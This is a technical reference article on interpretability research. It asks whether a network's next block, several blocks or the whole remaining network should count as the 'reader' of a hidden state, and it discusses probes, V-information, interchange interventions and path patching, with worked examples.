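# Which later computation counts as the reader of a neural network's hidden state: the next block or the whole remaining network

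## What it means for later layers to read a hidden state

Each layer of a neural network passes a list of numbers, called a hidden state, to the next. Interpretability research, which tries to explain how trained networks work, often studies these lists. A researcher may suspect that the numbers at some layer of a language model indicate that the subject of a sentence is plural, or that an addition needs a carry. But a long list of numbers can support many such claims, including some that the researcher has in effect made up. One way to tell a real encoding from an invented one is to check whether the rest of the network can read it. The answer depends on whether "the rest of the network" means only the next block or everything from there to the output.

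### Hidden states, blocks and the residual stream

A *hidden state* is the list of numbers a network computes at one layer. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, every token (a word or piece of a word) has its own hidden state at every layer. For example, when a mid-sized model processes "The keys next to the counter", the hidden state for "keys" at layer 5 is a list of a few thousand numbers.

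Two kinds of *blocks* sit between one hidden state and the next. Attention blocks move information between token positions, while MLP blocks (multi-layer perceptrons, small networks with a hidden layer of their own) work on one position at a time. Each block adds its output to a running sum, the *residual stream*, and every later block takes its input from that sum. Suppose the stream at "counter" holds (2, 0) and an attention block adds (0, 1) because the subject is plural. The next MLP block receives (2, 1), and a block ten layers later can still read that 1 unless a block in between has overwritten it. So the next block is only one of many that could use the information in a hidden state.

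### Probes and usable information

The simplest test for an encoding is a *probe*, a model trained to predict a variable from hidden states. For example, a researcher might collect hidden states from a thousand sentences, label each sentence singular or plural, fit a linear classifier, and test it on new sentences. Researchers have long argued about how powerful probes should be, since a powerful enough probe may learn the task by itself.

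Information theory offers a measure that seems not to depend on the choice of reader. The mutual information between the hidden state $R$ and the variable $A$, $I(R;A) = H(A) - H(A \mid R)$, is the number of bits by which knowing $R$ reduces uncertainty about $A$, however hard the prediction is to compute. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) adopts this measure and concludes that researchers should always use the best probe they can get. It also notes an awkward consequence, which is that the hidden states of models such as BERT, an early transformer, contain exactly as much information about a linguistic property as the original sentence does.

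Suppose that no two inputs produce the same hidden state. Then the hidden state fixes the input, so $p(a \mid r) = p(a \mid x)$ and $I(R;A) = I(X;A)$ for any variable $A$. If $A$ is a function of the input, the hidden state carries all $H(A)$ bits about it, whether $A$ is whether the subject is plural or whether the sentence has a prime number of letters. This is true at every layer, even in an untrained network. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) show in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that transformers at initialisation almost surely give different inputs different hidden states, if we ignore numerical rounding, and they think this is a good approximation in practice. Shannon's measure therefore does not distinguish the two variables in this respect, although a network that predicts verbs presumably computes only with whether the subject is plural. Grouping hidden states by whether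 the number of letters is prime would be a *gerrymandered encoding*, one that the analyst draws to fit a variable the network does not compute with.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, diagnose the problem with an example from cryptography. An intercepted, encrypted message has high mutual information with the enemy's plans, and is useless to anyone who cannot decrypt it. Their repair is to name the set of prediction functions $\mathcal{V}$ that an observer can use, and to count only what those functions extract:

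$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(R \to A) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(A \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(A \mid R), \qquad H_{\mathcal{V}}(A \mid R) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f[r](a)\right].$$

Here $f[r](a)$ is the probability that the function $f$ assigns to the true value $a$ given input $r$, and $\varnothing$ means no input. The *V-information* is the best average loss without the hidden state (the first term) minus the best average loss with it (the second term).

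A hidden state of two numbers shows how much V-information depends on $\mathcal{V}$. Let $R = (b_1, b_2)$ be two independent fair coin flips, written as 0 or 1, and let $A$ be 1 when they differ and 0 otherwise. The mutual information between $R$ and $A$ is 1 bit. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains only linear classifiers, the best one gives each answer a probability of one half, so the V-information is 0. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains networks with one hidden layer, like the one in an MLP block, the V-information is 1 bit. When $\mathcal{V}$ contains every function, V-information equals Shannon mutual information.

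Processing can add V-information, as decrypting a message does for its reader, though it can never add mutual information. A later layer may therefore make a variable easier to extract, which is consistent with the usual view of what layers do. The formula leaves the choice of $\mathcal{V}$ open.

### Swapping parts of hidden states

Unlike probing, which leaves the network's behaviour unchanged, the other family of tests involves altering a hidden state and observing the effect. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) give a small example in *Causal Abstraction*. The input is four shapes in two pairs, and the right output is True if both pairs match or neither does. An obvious algorithm computes $Y_1$, whether the first two shapes match, then $Y_2$, whether the last two match, and then checks whether $Y_1 = Y_2$. Geiger and colleagues set the weights of a small network by hand so that four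 neurons in its first hidden layer represent $Y_1$ and the other four represent $Y_2$.

Suppose the *base* input is pentagon, pentagon, triangle, square. The first pair matches, the second does not, and the output is False. The *source* input is square, pentagon, triangle, triangle, where the second pair does match. In an *interchange intervention*, we copy the four $Y_2$ neurons from the source run into the base run and let the network finish. The output changes to True, as it does in the algorithm when we set $Y_2$ to true and leave the rest alone.

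*Interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA) is the share of such swaps after which network and algorithm agree:

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\, y_{\text{network}}^{(n)} = y_{\text{algorithm}}^{(n)} \,\right],$$

where both outputs come from the $n$-th swap. With three shapes there are 81 inputs and 6,561 pairs of base and source, and the handmade network agrees with the algorithm on all of them. When interventions on a network match interventions on a simpler algorithm in this way, the algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of the network.

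In trained networks, a variable rarely sits in a single neuron and may be spread over many. Researchers therefore first apply an *alignment map* to the hidden state, an invertible function that re-describes it so that some coordinates stand for the algorithm's variables. If the variable is the sum of two neurons, the map can send $(h_1, h_2)$ to $(h_1 + h_2,\; h_1 - h_2)$. A base state (3, 1) then becomes (4, 2), and a source state (1, 5) becomes (6, −4). Replacing the base's first coordinate with the source's gives (6, 2), and undoing the map gives (4, 2), a hidden state with the source's sum and the base's difference. Distributed alignment search, the standard method, finds the map by gradient descent. It holds the network's weights fixed and adjusts the map until the network's outputs after swaps match the algorithm's.

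In the construction that Geiger and colleagues describe, the analyst labels a pattern of numbers with the value that the algorithm's variable takes on the input that produced it. This labelling fails only if two inputs with different values leave the same numbers in the part to be swapped. Where hidden states determine the input, a flexible enough map can always prevent that. The swap test therefore has the same weakness on the input side as Shannon information, and anything it proves must come from the layers after the swap.

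### The dilemma and the proposed remedy

Most work restricts alignment maps to linear ones, usually rotations, which may miss variables that a network encodes non-linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) gives the example of small recurrent networks, trained to repeat sequences of symbols, whose encodings are non-linear, though it also reports no known case of a pretrained large language model encoding a causal variable non-linearly. Lifting the restriction creates a worse problem. Sutter and colleagues prove, under fairly mild assumptions, that if arbitrary maps are allowed, any algorithm is a causal abstraction of any network. A match that one could find for almost any network and any algorithm is a *trivial causal abstraction*, and it is no evidence about the particular network being studied. Sutter and colleagues call this problem the non-linear representation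 dilemma, and they offer no principled way to balance a map's complexity against its accuracy.

This reference examines a remedy that takes the restriction from the network itself. A variable counts as encoded only if the network's own later layers can read it, rather than only if its encoding is linear. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022) proposed a similar idea for probes in *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, arguing that a probe should have the architecture of a component of the network. Similarly, neuroscientists often use a linear decoder as a proxy for what the next brain area could extract.

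In neuroscience, too, whether a signal can be read depends on what counts as the reader. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review of how several fields understand representation, discusses the output of the retina, which contains the information needed to tell a cat from a dog, but only in a form that takes a complicated non-linear decoder to extract. Many neuroscientists reserve the word "explicit" for information that a single plausible stage of further processing can reach, and by that standard the retina does not represent object identity. But the rest of the person's brain is plainly able to decode it. If the rest of the brain counts as the reader, the same retinal signal does represent object identity, at least for that person.

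### Three settings of a reader

The *reader* is the later computation whose success determines whether the hidden state can be read. We must first specify whether the reader is one block, several blocks, or the whole *remaining network*, meaning all computation from the hidden state to the output. In the coin example above, one MLP block is enough, but a linear readout is not. Other variables may need several blocks in sequence, with attention retrieving information that an MLP block then combines.

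The reader's weights also matter. A *frozen reader* keeps the network's actual weights, while a *retrained reader* keeps only the architecture, and the analyst fits new weights to extract the variable. Retraining measures what a component with this architecture could extract, which may be far more than the existing component does extract. It suits V-information better, because V-information is defined by the best function in a set. Xu and colleagues require the set to include the option of ignoring the hidden state, and *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021) notes that most neural models easily meet this requirement, provided that none of their parameters are frozen during fine-tuning. A frozen reader is a single function, so on its own it generally fails the requirement, and it can score below zero, which is worse than guessing from base rates. Using a frozen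 block also requires the analyst to decide what in its output vector counts as a prediction of "plural".

If the reader is retrained, a longer one will extract at least as much as a shorter one, because blocks add to the residual stream and an extra block can learn to add nothing. This isn't guaranteed for a frozen reader, because the next block may use a variable that later blocks then overwrite.

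The criterion for a successful reading also varies. It may require the reader to predict the variable, or the output to change as the algorithm specifies when the variable changes. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) cites evidence from human vision that the first can be met without the second: an object's category is decodable across much of the visual system, but only some of those areas predict how people categorise what they see. *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026) defines the distinction formally. A family of readouts decodes a variable $M$ if some member predicts it with an error below a set tolerance, and a classifier uses $M$ if forcing $M$ to one value rather than another changes the distribution of its outputs. IIA is stricter than this second condition, since the output must change in the way the algorithm specifies.

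The stricter criterion may not always give the more trustworthy verdict, as a thought experiment in *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows. Suppose a language model makes verbs agree with their subjects in number, and we add one neuron that is −1 for masculine subjects and +1 for feminine ones. The neuron has no outgoing weights, so the model's behaviour doesn't change. A probe trained on the enlarged hidden state will predict gender perfectly, but no later block can respond to the new neuron. Now let $g$ be that neuron and $n$ the coordinate that later layers use for number, −1 for singular and +1 for plural, and rewrite the state as $u = g$ and $w = n - g$. For "The man next to the counter", $u = -1$ and $w = 0$. Replacing $u$ with +1, its value in a sentence about a woman, and inverting the map gives $n = +1$, so the verb becomes plural. Gender then appears to control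 grammatical number, although it doesn't in this model, and the map that produces this result is linear.

The same paper reports a real case in Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta. Swapping values within one plane of its hidden state changes the tens digit of a sum as a carry would. But deleting the plane lowers the model's accuracy on two-digit addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%. This is strong evidence that the model does not normally rely on the plane, but not proof, because networks can sometimes compensate for a deletion.

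The three settings give twelve combinations. The table puts one known method in each cell that has an obvious occupant.

| Reach of the reader | Weights | Success means predicting the variable | Success means changing the output as the algorithm says |
|---|---|---|---|
| One block | Frozen | BERT's own attention weights, scored against syntax trees (Pimentel and colleagues) | Path patching into one receiving block |
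| One block | Retrained | A probe with the form of an attention head (Pimentel and colleagues) | – |
| Several blocks | Frozen | – | Path patching along a chosen chain of blocks |
| Several blocks | Retrained | – | – |
| Whole remaining network | Frozen | Ordinary task accuracy, where the variable is the output itself | Distributed alignment search |
| Whole remaining network | Retrained | Fine-tuning a whole model on the input text (*Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*) | – |

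Path patching is an interchange intervention that lets the swapped values travel only along chosen paths. The effect is measured at the output, after it has passed through the rest of the network, so "one block" here describes where the change enters. The last column has gaps for retrained readers because, once the analyst refits the later layers, a match with the algorithm is a fact about the refitted network rather than the original. The table omits ordinary linear probes because a linear classifier on a middle layer usually doesn't copy any component of the network. At the final layer, where many models apply a linear readout, a linear probe counts as a retrained reader because it is a retrained version of that readout.

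Published work mostly fixes these settings without arguing for them. Distributed alignment search measures success at the output because the correspondence between network and algorithm is given in advance only there. That is a sensible reason for choosing a training objective, but it is little help in deciding what should count as an encoding. Pimentel and colleagues do argue for giving a probe the same architecture as a component of the network. They choose the attention head because only attention has access to several words at once. That is a reason to study attention when the variable is syntax, but it doesn't settle whether the reader should be the next block or the whole remaining network.

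## One attention or MLP block as the reader

The main reason for taking a single block as the reader is that a network computes in steps, and a variable can affect the next step only if that step can use the form the variable is in. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) make this argument in *Toy Models of Superposition* for variables that a network stores linearly. Each such variable has its own direction, and the hidden state is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the strength of its variable.

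### Reading in a single step

Suppose a hidden state has two numbers, with the direction (0.6, 0.8) standing for plural and (0.8, −0.6) for past tense. A verb with a plural strength of 2 and a past-tense strength of 1 then has the hidden state (2, 1). A neuron in the next layer with input weights (0.6, 0.8) computes 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2, which is the plural strength. Changing the tense doesn't affect this result, because the two directions are at right angles.

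Networks can also store more variables than a hidden state has numbers, which Elhage and colleagues call superposition. The variables' directions then cannot all be at right angles. For example, three directions in a plane can be 120 degrees apart. If only the second variable is present, with strength 1, a neuron pointing along the first direction receives −0.5 rather than 0. Many neurons apply a function called ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, so this neuron would output 0. If the first and second variables are both present with strength 1, it would output 0.5 instead of 1, so the arrangement suits variables that rarely occur together.

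If a network stored a variable non-linearly, a neuron in the next layer couldn't select it in this way. Elhage and colleagues accept that a network could use such a code and retrieve the contents over several layers, and construct an example. They expect non-linear codes to be inefficient for networks in general, but offer this as an intuition rather than a result.

The reader in their argument is a single neuron, which is much smaller than a block. An MLP block combines the outputs of thousands of neurons, and an attention block can compare different positions in the text. A block can therefore extract more than linear variables.

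### An attention head trained to read syntax

Under Pimentel and colleagues' *architectural bottleneck principle*, a probe should exactly match a component of the network. They test this with the attention head, one of several units that work in parallel within an attention block. They probe for the sentence's dependency tree, which links each word to the word it depends on. In "The keys rust", "the" depends on "keys", which depends on "rust".

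An attention head has a key matrix $K$ and a query matrix $Q$. It uses them to compare the hidden states $r_i$ and $r_j$ at two positions, and then turns the results into weights that sum to 1:

$$\alpha_{ij} = (K r_i)^\top (Q r_j), \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{e^{\alpha_{ij}}}{\sum_{j'} e^{\alpha_{ij'}}}.$$

In the language model, these weights control how much information moves between positions. In the probe, they are scores for the possible links in the tree. The probability of a whole tree $a$ is the product of the scores of its links, divided by the sum of such products over all possible trees:

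$$q(a \mid r) = \frac{\prod_{(i,j) \in a} w_{ij}}{\sum_{a'} \prod_{(i,j) \in a'} w_{ij}}.$$

The two-word sentence "Keys rust" has only two possible trees, with an extra vector of zeros standing for the root. In the correct tree, the root links to "rust" and "rust" links to "keys". In the other, the root links to "keys" and "keys" links to "rust". If the links score 0.6 and 0.5 in the correct tree and 0.25 and 0.4 in the wrong one, their products are 0.3 and 0.1. The probe divides the correct tree's product by the sum of both, giving it a probability of 0.3/0.4 = 0.75 and a loss of about 0.42 bits. The English sentences in the data average 15 words, which allows roughly 3 × 10¹⁶ trees, so Pimentel and colleagues use a theorem from graph theory to compute that sum without listing every tree.

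They start $K$ and $Q$ at random values and train them to give correct trees a high probability, while the language model's weights stay fixed. They also train a version that receives only word positions. The difference between the two average losses is an estimate of V-information, where $\mathcal{V}$ contains every distribution over trees that an attention head could produce.

| Model | Most informative layer | Bits the probe extracts | Share of the estimated total (31.2 bits) |
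|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 7 | 28.0 | 90% |
| RoBERTa | 9 | 25.5 | 82% |
| ALBERT | 7 | 27.7 | 89% |

The total of 31.2 bits is an estimate, made with a more powerful neural parser, of all the information an English sentence contains about its tree. Pimentel and colleagues also tried a symmetric version of the probe, in which $K$ and $Q$ are the same matrix, as in some earlier syntax probes. It recovered at most 23 bits. The earlier probes had probably underestimated what attention could extract, because they were more restricted than a real attention head.

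The probe did not find most of the tree in an untrained transformer with BERT's architecture. This is encouraging for short readers, because it means a retrained attention head is strict enough to distinguish a trained network from an untrained one, which Shannon information generally doesn't do.

Finally, Pimentel and colleagues replaced the trained matrices with BERT's own. They scored each head by how often its attention weights picked out the correct parent of a word, and no head's weights strongly resembled syntax trees. So although an attention head could read most of the tree, no single head in BERT appears to do so. BERT may still use syntax. Each head might handle only some kinds of link, as Pimentel and colleagues suggest, or a head might use syntax in the content it moves rather than in choosing where to move it from.

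Pimentel and colleagues therefore treat their figures as upper bounds on what a component extracts. The bounds apply to one head, and several heads or a longer part of the network might extract more.

Another argument for small readers is practical. An analyst's test loss exceeds the true uncertainty about the variable for three reasons: the probe's architecture can't express the best prediction, training doesn't find the best weights the architecture allows, and the test set is finite. V-information is meant to capture only the first. For a probe the size of BERT, Pimentel and colleagues expect the architecture's limits to matter less than imperfect training, and warn that the measurement may then be vacuous. This is a good reason to prefer a small probe when the analyst has to train it, but it doesn't apply to a frozen reader, which needs no training.

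### Variables that a linear readout misses

The earlier example of two coin flips, $a$ and $b$, shows how one MLP block can read more than a linear readout. Whether the flips differ is a function known as exclusive or, or XOR. A linear classifier would need weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ and a constant $c$ such that $w_1 + c$ and $w_2 + c$ are positive, while $c$ and $w_1 + w_2 + c$ are not. Adding the first two expressions gives $w_1 + w_2 + 2c > 0$, while adding the last two gives $w_1 + w_2 + 2c \le 0$, so no such weights exist. But two ReLU neurons and a linear map compute the variable exactly:

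$$\text{XOR}(a, b) = \text{ReLU}(a + b) - 2\,\text{ReLU}(a + b - 1).$$

When both flips are 0, the result is 0. When exactly one is 1, the result is 1 − 0 = 1, and when both are 1, it is 2 − 2 = 0.

BlueDot's *Technical AI Safety Puzzle #1*, a public competition, provides a trained network with a similar property. A fixed language model turns a short text into a list of numbers, and a small five-layer network uses them to predict eight yes-or-no features, such as whether the text mentions a food. After a particular layer, seven of the features are linear and one is not. Entrants had to find the nonlinear one.

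The exception is the feature for whether the text mentions a country. In one entrant's analysis, linear probes for this feature had an accuracy of 0.99 at the first hidden layer, 0.43 at the second and 0.96 at the third. A probe with its own hidden layer reached 0.96 at the second layer. A linear test would therefore suggest that the network lost the information and then recovered it, which is impossible when each layer receives only the output of the one before.

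Entrants described the geometry slightly differently. In the simplest description, the network uses one direction for two features. Texts that mention a food lie towards one end, and the rest lie towards the other. Texts that mention a country lie closer to the middle than those that don't. If $x$ is the position along this direction, the sign of $x$ indicates food and its size indicates country. Two neurons can compute the size, since $|x| = \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x)$.

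The network's next layer does something much like this. Another entrant, who described the code as a distance from the centre of a plane, looked at the 16 units in that layer that matter most for country. Each unit responds on only one side of a line across the plane, and together they approximate the distance from the centre. When this entrant edited the hidden states to move texts without a country towards the centre, the network's answer about country changed 82.1% of the time. Moving texts with a country outwards changed it 99.2% of the time. These edits changed the answers about the other seven features in about 1% of cases.

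Here an analyst reaches the wrong conclusion with a linear reader but the right one with a one-layer reader, whether they retrain that layer or use the network's own weights. However, BlueDot chose this network because it is unusual, and according to the puzzle's introduction, most networks represent features linearly. The network shows that nonlinear codes are possible, but it is not evidence that they are common in language models.

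### Readers that learn the task themselves

The flexibility that lets a block read XOR also lets a retrained block read variables that the network has no use for. Suppose one direction in a hidden state holds the number of letters in the sentence. A weighted sum of ReLU neurons is a piecewise linear function whose bends can be placed anywhere, so about $N$ neurons are enough to produce any chosen values at the whole numbers from 0 to $N$. An MLP block with a few thousand neurons, which is normal for a language model, could therefore compute whether the number of letters is prime for any sentence of ordinary length. A test that retrains the block would then count the hidden state as encoding primality, which is the gerrymandered encoding that the test was supposed to exclude.

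Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured this problem with random labels in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. For part-of-speech tagging, they gave each distinct word a random one of the 45 tags, so "keys" might always be labelled an adverb. A probe can predict these labels only by recognising each word and memorising its label. For syntax, they randomly assigned each distinct word a rule that always links it to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last. They define a probe's *selectivity* as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task, which uses the random labels.

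They tested probes on the hidden states of ELMo, a language model that predates BERT. The results with their default settings were as follows.

| Task | Probe | Real labels (%) | Random labels (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech | One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Syntactic links | Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Syntactic links | One hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |

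ELMo can't have computed with the random labels, because they didn't exist when it was trained. The labels are gerrymandered encodings by construction, yet a probe with one hidden layer, much like an MLP block, predicted most of them. The bilinear probe scores a pair of words by $r_i^\top A r_j$, which is the formula an attention head uses, with $A = K^\top Q$, so a retrained attention head may also learn arbitrary labels. A head of BERT's size has less capacity than Hewitt and Liang's default probe, because its $K$ and $Q$ reduce each hidden state to 64 numbers, while the default probe allowed up to 1,000.

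Hewitt and Liang made the probes more selective by shrinking them. With 10 hidden neurons, the part-of-speech probe still reached 97.2% on the real labels but fell to 80.6% on the random ones. They conclude that the usual probes, with hundreds of hidden neurons or more, are larger than necessary. This conflicts with the architectural bottleneck principle, which requires a probe for BERT's MLP block to have 3,072 hidden neurons, as many as the block itself. A probe of that size may correctly measure what the block could learn to extract, but if it can also learn random labels, it is a poor test of whether the hidden state really encodes the property.

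Comparing layers by probe accuracy alone can also mislead, because selectivity may rank them differently. A linear probe for part of speech was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer probably makes individual words easier to identify, which helps a probe memorise.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a method that extracts answers from a language model with a learned prompt. The method reached 74.48% on random part-of-speech labels, only 19.80 points less than on the real ones. That gap made it the least selective method in the comparison, although the paper's other experiments indicated that it was the most selective. The paper therefore disputes the assumption behind control tasks that random labels must be absent from the hidden states just because they are random.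 This objection seems right, since a hidden state that identifies a word also determines any label that depends only on the word. Selectivity is better understood as how much harder it is for a given probe to look up random labels than to predict the real ones.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether copying in a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will lead to success. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position. One of the paper's control tasks therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. The real probes beat this control in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

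High selectivity makes memorisation a less likely explanation for a probe's accuracy, but it doesn't show whether any later block responds to the property. A probe for the unconnected gender neuron in Sutter and colleagues' thought experiment could be highly selective, even though the neuron has no effect on the model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, treats high selectivity as a sign that the hidden state encodes a property, which is too strong if "encodes" means that the network can use the property.

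### Combinations that nobody trained the network to compute

Memorisation is less of a worry if the analyst keeps the block's own weights and fits only a linear probe to the hidden state after the block. In the BlueDot network, for example, linear accuracy rises from 0.43 to 0.96, which shows that the network's own third layer converts the country feature into a linear form. The analyst also doesn't have to decide by hand which part of a block's output counts as a prediction.

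However, a block may make a variable linearly readable by accident. Suppose the residual stream still holds two binary variables, $a$ and $b$, after a block computes one neuron with arbitrary weights, $n = \text{ReLU}(0.7a + 0.4b - 0.5)$. The neuron outputs 0.6 when both variables are 1, 0.2 when only $a$ is 1, and 0 otherwise. A linear readout of $a$, $b$ and $n$ can then compute the XOR of $a$ and $b$ exactly, as $2a + b - 5n$, even though the neuron wasn't trained to help with XOR and the network may never use this combination.

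Sam Marks (2024), in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, looked for XORs of unrelated features in LLaMA-2-13B, expecting not to find them. He took true and false statements about the locations of cities, some containing the word "not", and put "Alice:" or "Bob:" in front of each. He then trained linear probes to detect the XOR of "starts with Alice" and "contains not", which the model has no obvious reason to compute. The probes were almost perfectly accurate on statements outside their training data. A probe that computed "at least one of the two" would reach only 75%, because that matches the XOR in three of the four cases.

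Marks also shuffled the model's weights to see whether the XOR would appear without training. Linear probes could still tell Alice from Bob, but their accuracy on the XOR no longer exceeded 75%. A commenter on the post ran a cleaner test by passing artificial lists of features through ten random MLP layers with residual connections. Linear probes couldn't find the XORs when each feature appeared once in the input, but they could when the input contained many copies of each feature. This may be because copying increases the number of neurons without increasing the number of distinct pairs of features. So an untrained non-linear layer can expose XORs of arbitrary features, but doesn't always.

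The result for trained models is also uncertain. In the replies to Marks, one researcher reported that probes for a comparable XOR in another model scored at most 75%, while probes for the two separate features scored above 90%. In Pythia-70m, a much smaller model, another commenter found scores above 75% only in the last layer and at one stage of training.

Commenters suggested that a model may compute one feature slightly differently when another is present, perhaps because the same attention heads help with both, and that a probe can pick up the difference. The XOR would then be a side effect. Combinations with "not" may instead help the model handle negation, in which case this particular XOR isn't arbitrary. The experiments don't show which explanation is right. In either case, a linear probe placed after a frozen block can find a variable that no later block uses.

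### Frozen blocks that ignore a variable

A block with fixed weights may also ignore information that it could easily have learned to read. One entrant in the BlueDot competition trained a new version of the network, using three of the 64 numbers in a hidden state to place texts with a country on an inner sphere and other texts on an outer one. Distance from the centre then separated the two groups almost perfectly. But replacing the three numbers for "no country" with those for "country" changed the network's score for country by only about 0.02, because the later layers were using the other 61 numbers. After further training that pushed the later layers to use the spheres, the same replacement changed the score by about 3.1.

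A retrained layer would have read the spheres both before and after this extra training, whereas the network's own later layers read them only afterwards. Testing with those layers, kept frozen, is the better way to learn what the network computes with. The BlueDot network has no residual stream, so anything that affects its output has to pass through the next layer.

In a transformer, a variable can bypass the next block through the residual stream. Suppose one number in the hidden state marks the subject as plural, and a later attention block uses it to choose the verb. If the next MLP block gives that number zero weight, a test that uses only this frozen block as the reader will miss the variable, although a retrained copy of the block would easily detect it. An analyst who uses single frozen blocks as readers therefore has to test every later block that receives the hidden state, and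 would still miss variables that take several blocks to decode.

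## Several blocks as the reader

A reader made up of several blocks can decode variables that no single block can, but "several blocks" can mean two things. In *direct reading*, one later block, at any distance, reads the variable directly from the hidden state. In a *chain*, one block reads the variable and writes something derived from it, which a later block then reads.

### Reading at a distance

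Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. If an early block writes to the stream with output weights $W_O$ and a later one reads it with input weights $W_I$, the product $W_I W_O$ gives the strength of the connection between them. For example, an attention block might write "plural" along the direction (0, 1). A neuron with input weights (0, 3) then picks it up with strength 3, and a neuron with input weights (3, 0) doesn't pick it up at all. The number of blocks in between doesn't appear in the product. (This leaves aside the rescaling that most transformers apply before each block.)

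Space in the stream is scarce, so there is some pressure to remove what earlier blocks wrote. An MLP block typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so by layer 25 the neurons in earlier layers outnumber the dimensions by about 100 to 1. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and attention heads clear space by reading a direction and writing its negative. *Talking Heads* finds that layers in two language models write features into small subspaces of the stream, and later layers read them from there.

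So a block ten layers later may be only one step away. In this section, a reader of $k$ blocks is one in which $k$ blocks process the variable in sequence, regardless of how many layers the variable passes.

### Direct paths and chains

An ordinary interchange intervention can't distinguish direct reading from a chain, because the swapped values reach every later block. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) points out that if block A affects block C, the effect looks the same whether it is direct or goes only through block B. Path patching can separate the two cases.

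Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, explain the method with a network of two residual layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$. Written out in full, its output is $f_1(f_0(x) + x) + f_0(x) + x$. The input $x$ occurs four times, once for each path through the network, and each occurrence can have its own label:

$$G(x_0, x_1, x_2, x_3) = f_1(f_0(x_3) + x_2) + f_0(x_1) + x_0.$$

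Changing only $x_2$ shows what $f_1$ reads directly, while changing only $x_3$ shows what it reads through $f_0$. For example, let $f_0(x) = 2x$ and $f_1(x) = \text{ReLU}(x - 4)$, with $x = 3$. The output is 5 + 6 + 3 = 14. If $x_2$ becomes 1, the output falls by 2 to 12, and if $x_3$ becomes 1, it falls by 4 to 10. If both change, it falls by 5 to 9, not by 6, because the two paths meet in a non-linear function and their effects don't add.

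Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues applied this to a transformer with two attention layers and no MLPs. They studied induction, in which a model completes "N" with "athan" when "Nathan" appeared earlier in the text. An induction head in the second layer finds the earlier "N" and copies what came after it. In the simplest account, the head reads the token to be copied directly from the stream, without using the first layer's output. The table compares this account with one that also allows paths through first-layer heads at the same token.

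| What the induction heads read | Direct path only | Direct path and paths through first-layer heads |
|---|---|---|
| The token to copy | 64.1% | 86.2% |
| The token to search for | 48.7% | 72.6% |

On this scale, 100% means that the patched model has the same loss as the original on every example, and 0% means that it does no better than if the induction heads received input from an unrelated text. Many first-layer heads attend mostly to their own position, so they write a second, transformed copy of the token into the stream. The induction heads seem to have adapted to reading both copies. A test that allows only direct reading would therefore underestimate how much these heads depend on the token, even though the token is easy to decode.

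*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced path patching in a study of GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers. The model has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". To test whether one attention head reads another's output, Wang and colleagues first run the model on this sentence and on a version with three unrelated names. They then rerun the original sentence, replacing the sending head's output with its output from the other version and holding all other heads at their original outputs, and record the input the receiving head gets. In a last run on the original sentence, they give the receiving head that input, let the layers after it respond normally, and measure how much the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" falls.

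Four heads in layers 7 and 8 steer the heads that copy the answer, in layers 9 and 10, away from the repeated name, mainly by passing on the name's earlier position. When Wang and colleagues reversed this position signal, the model's preference for "Mary" fell from 3.55 to −0.99, so it then favoured "John". The four heads get the position from other heads, some of which rely on still earlier heads in layers 2 and 4. This chain runs through several attention blocks, and some of its links skip a layer.

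However, Wang and colleagues recompute the MLPs between sender and receiver, so the effect they call direct may still pass through several MLP blocks. A strict test of direct reading has to hold those MLPs fixed as well. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) does this when it patches only the connection from one MLP to the output, which rules out any contribution from later components.

Path patching is also limited because it measures whether a set of paths is sufficient, not whether it is complete, as Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues note. If a model decides by majority vote among identical components, any set of paths that contains a majority gets a perfect score. So even if the direct paths explain everything, the model may still use chains too. When Wang and colleagues removed the heads in GPT-2 small that normally copy the answer, the preference for "Mary" fell by only 5% because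 backup heads took over. A frozen reader can therefore read differently after the analyst alters part of it.

### How length affects the verdict

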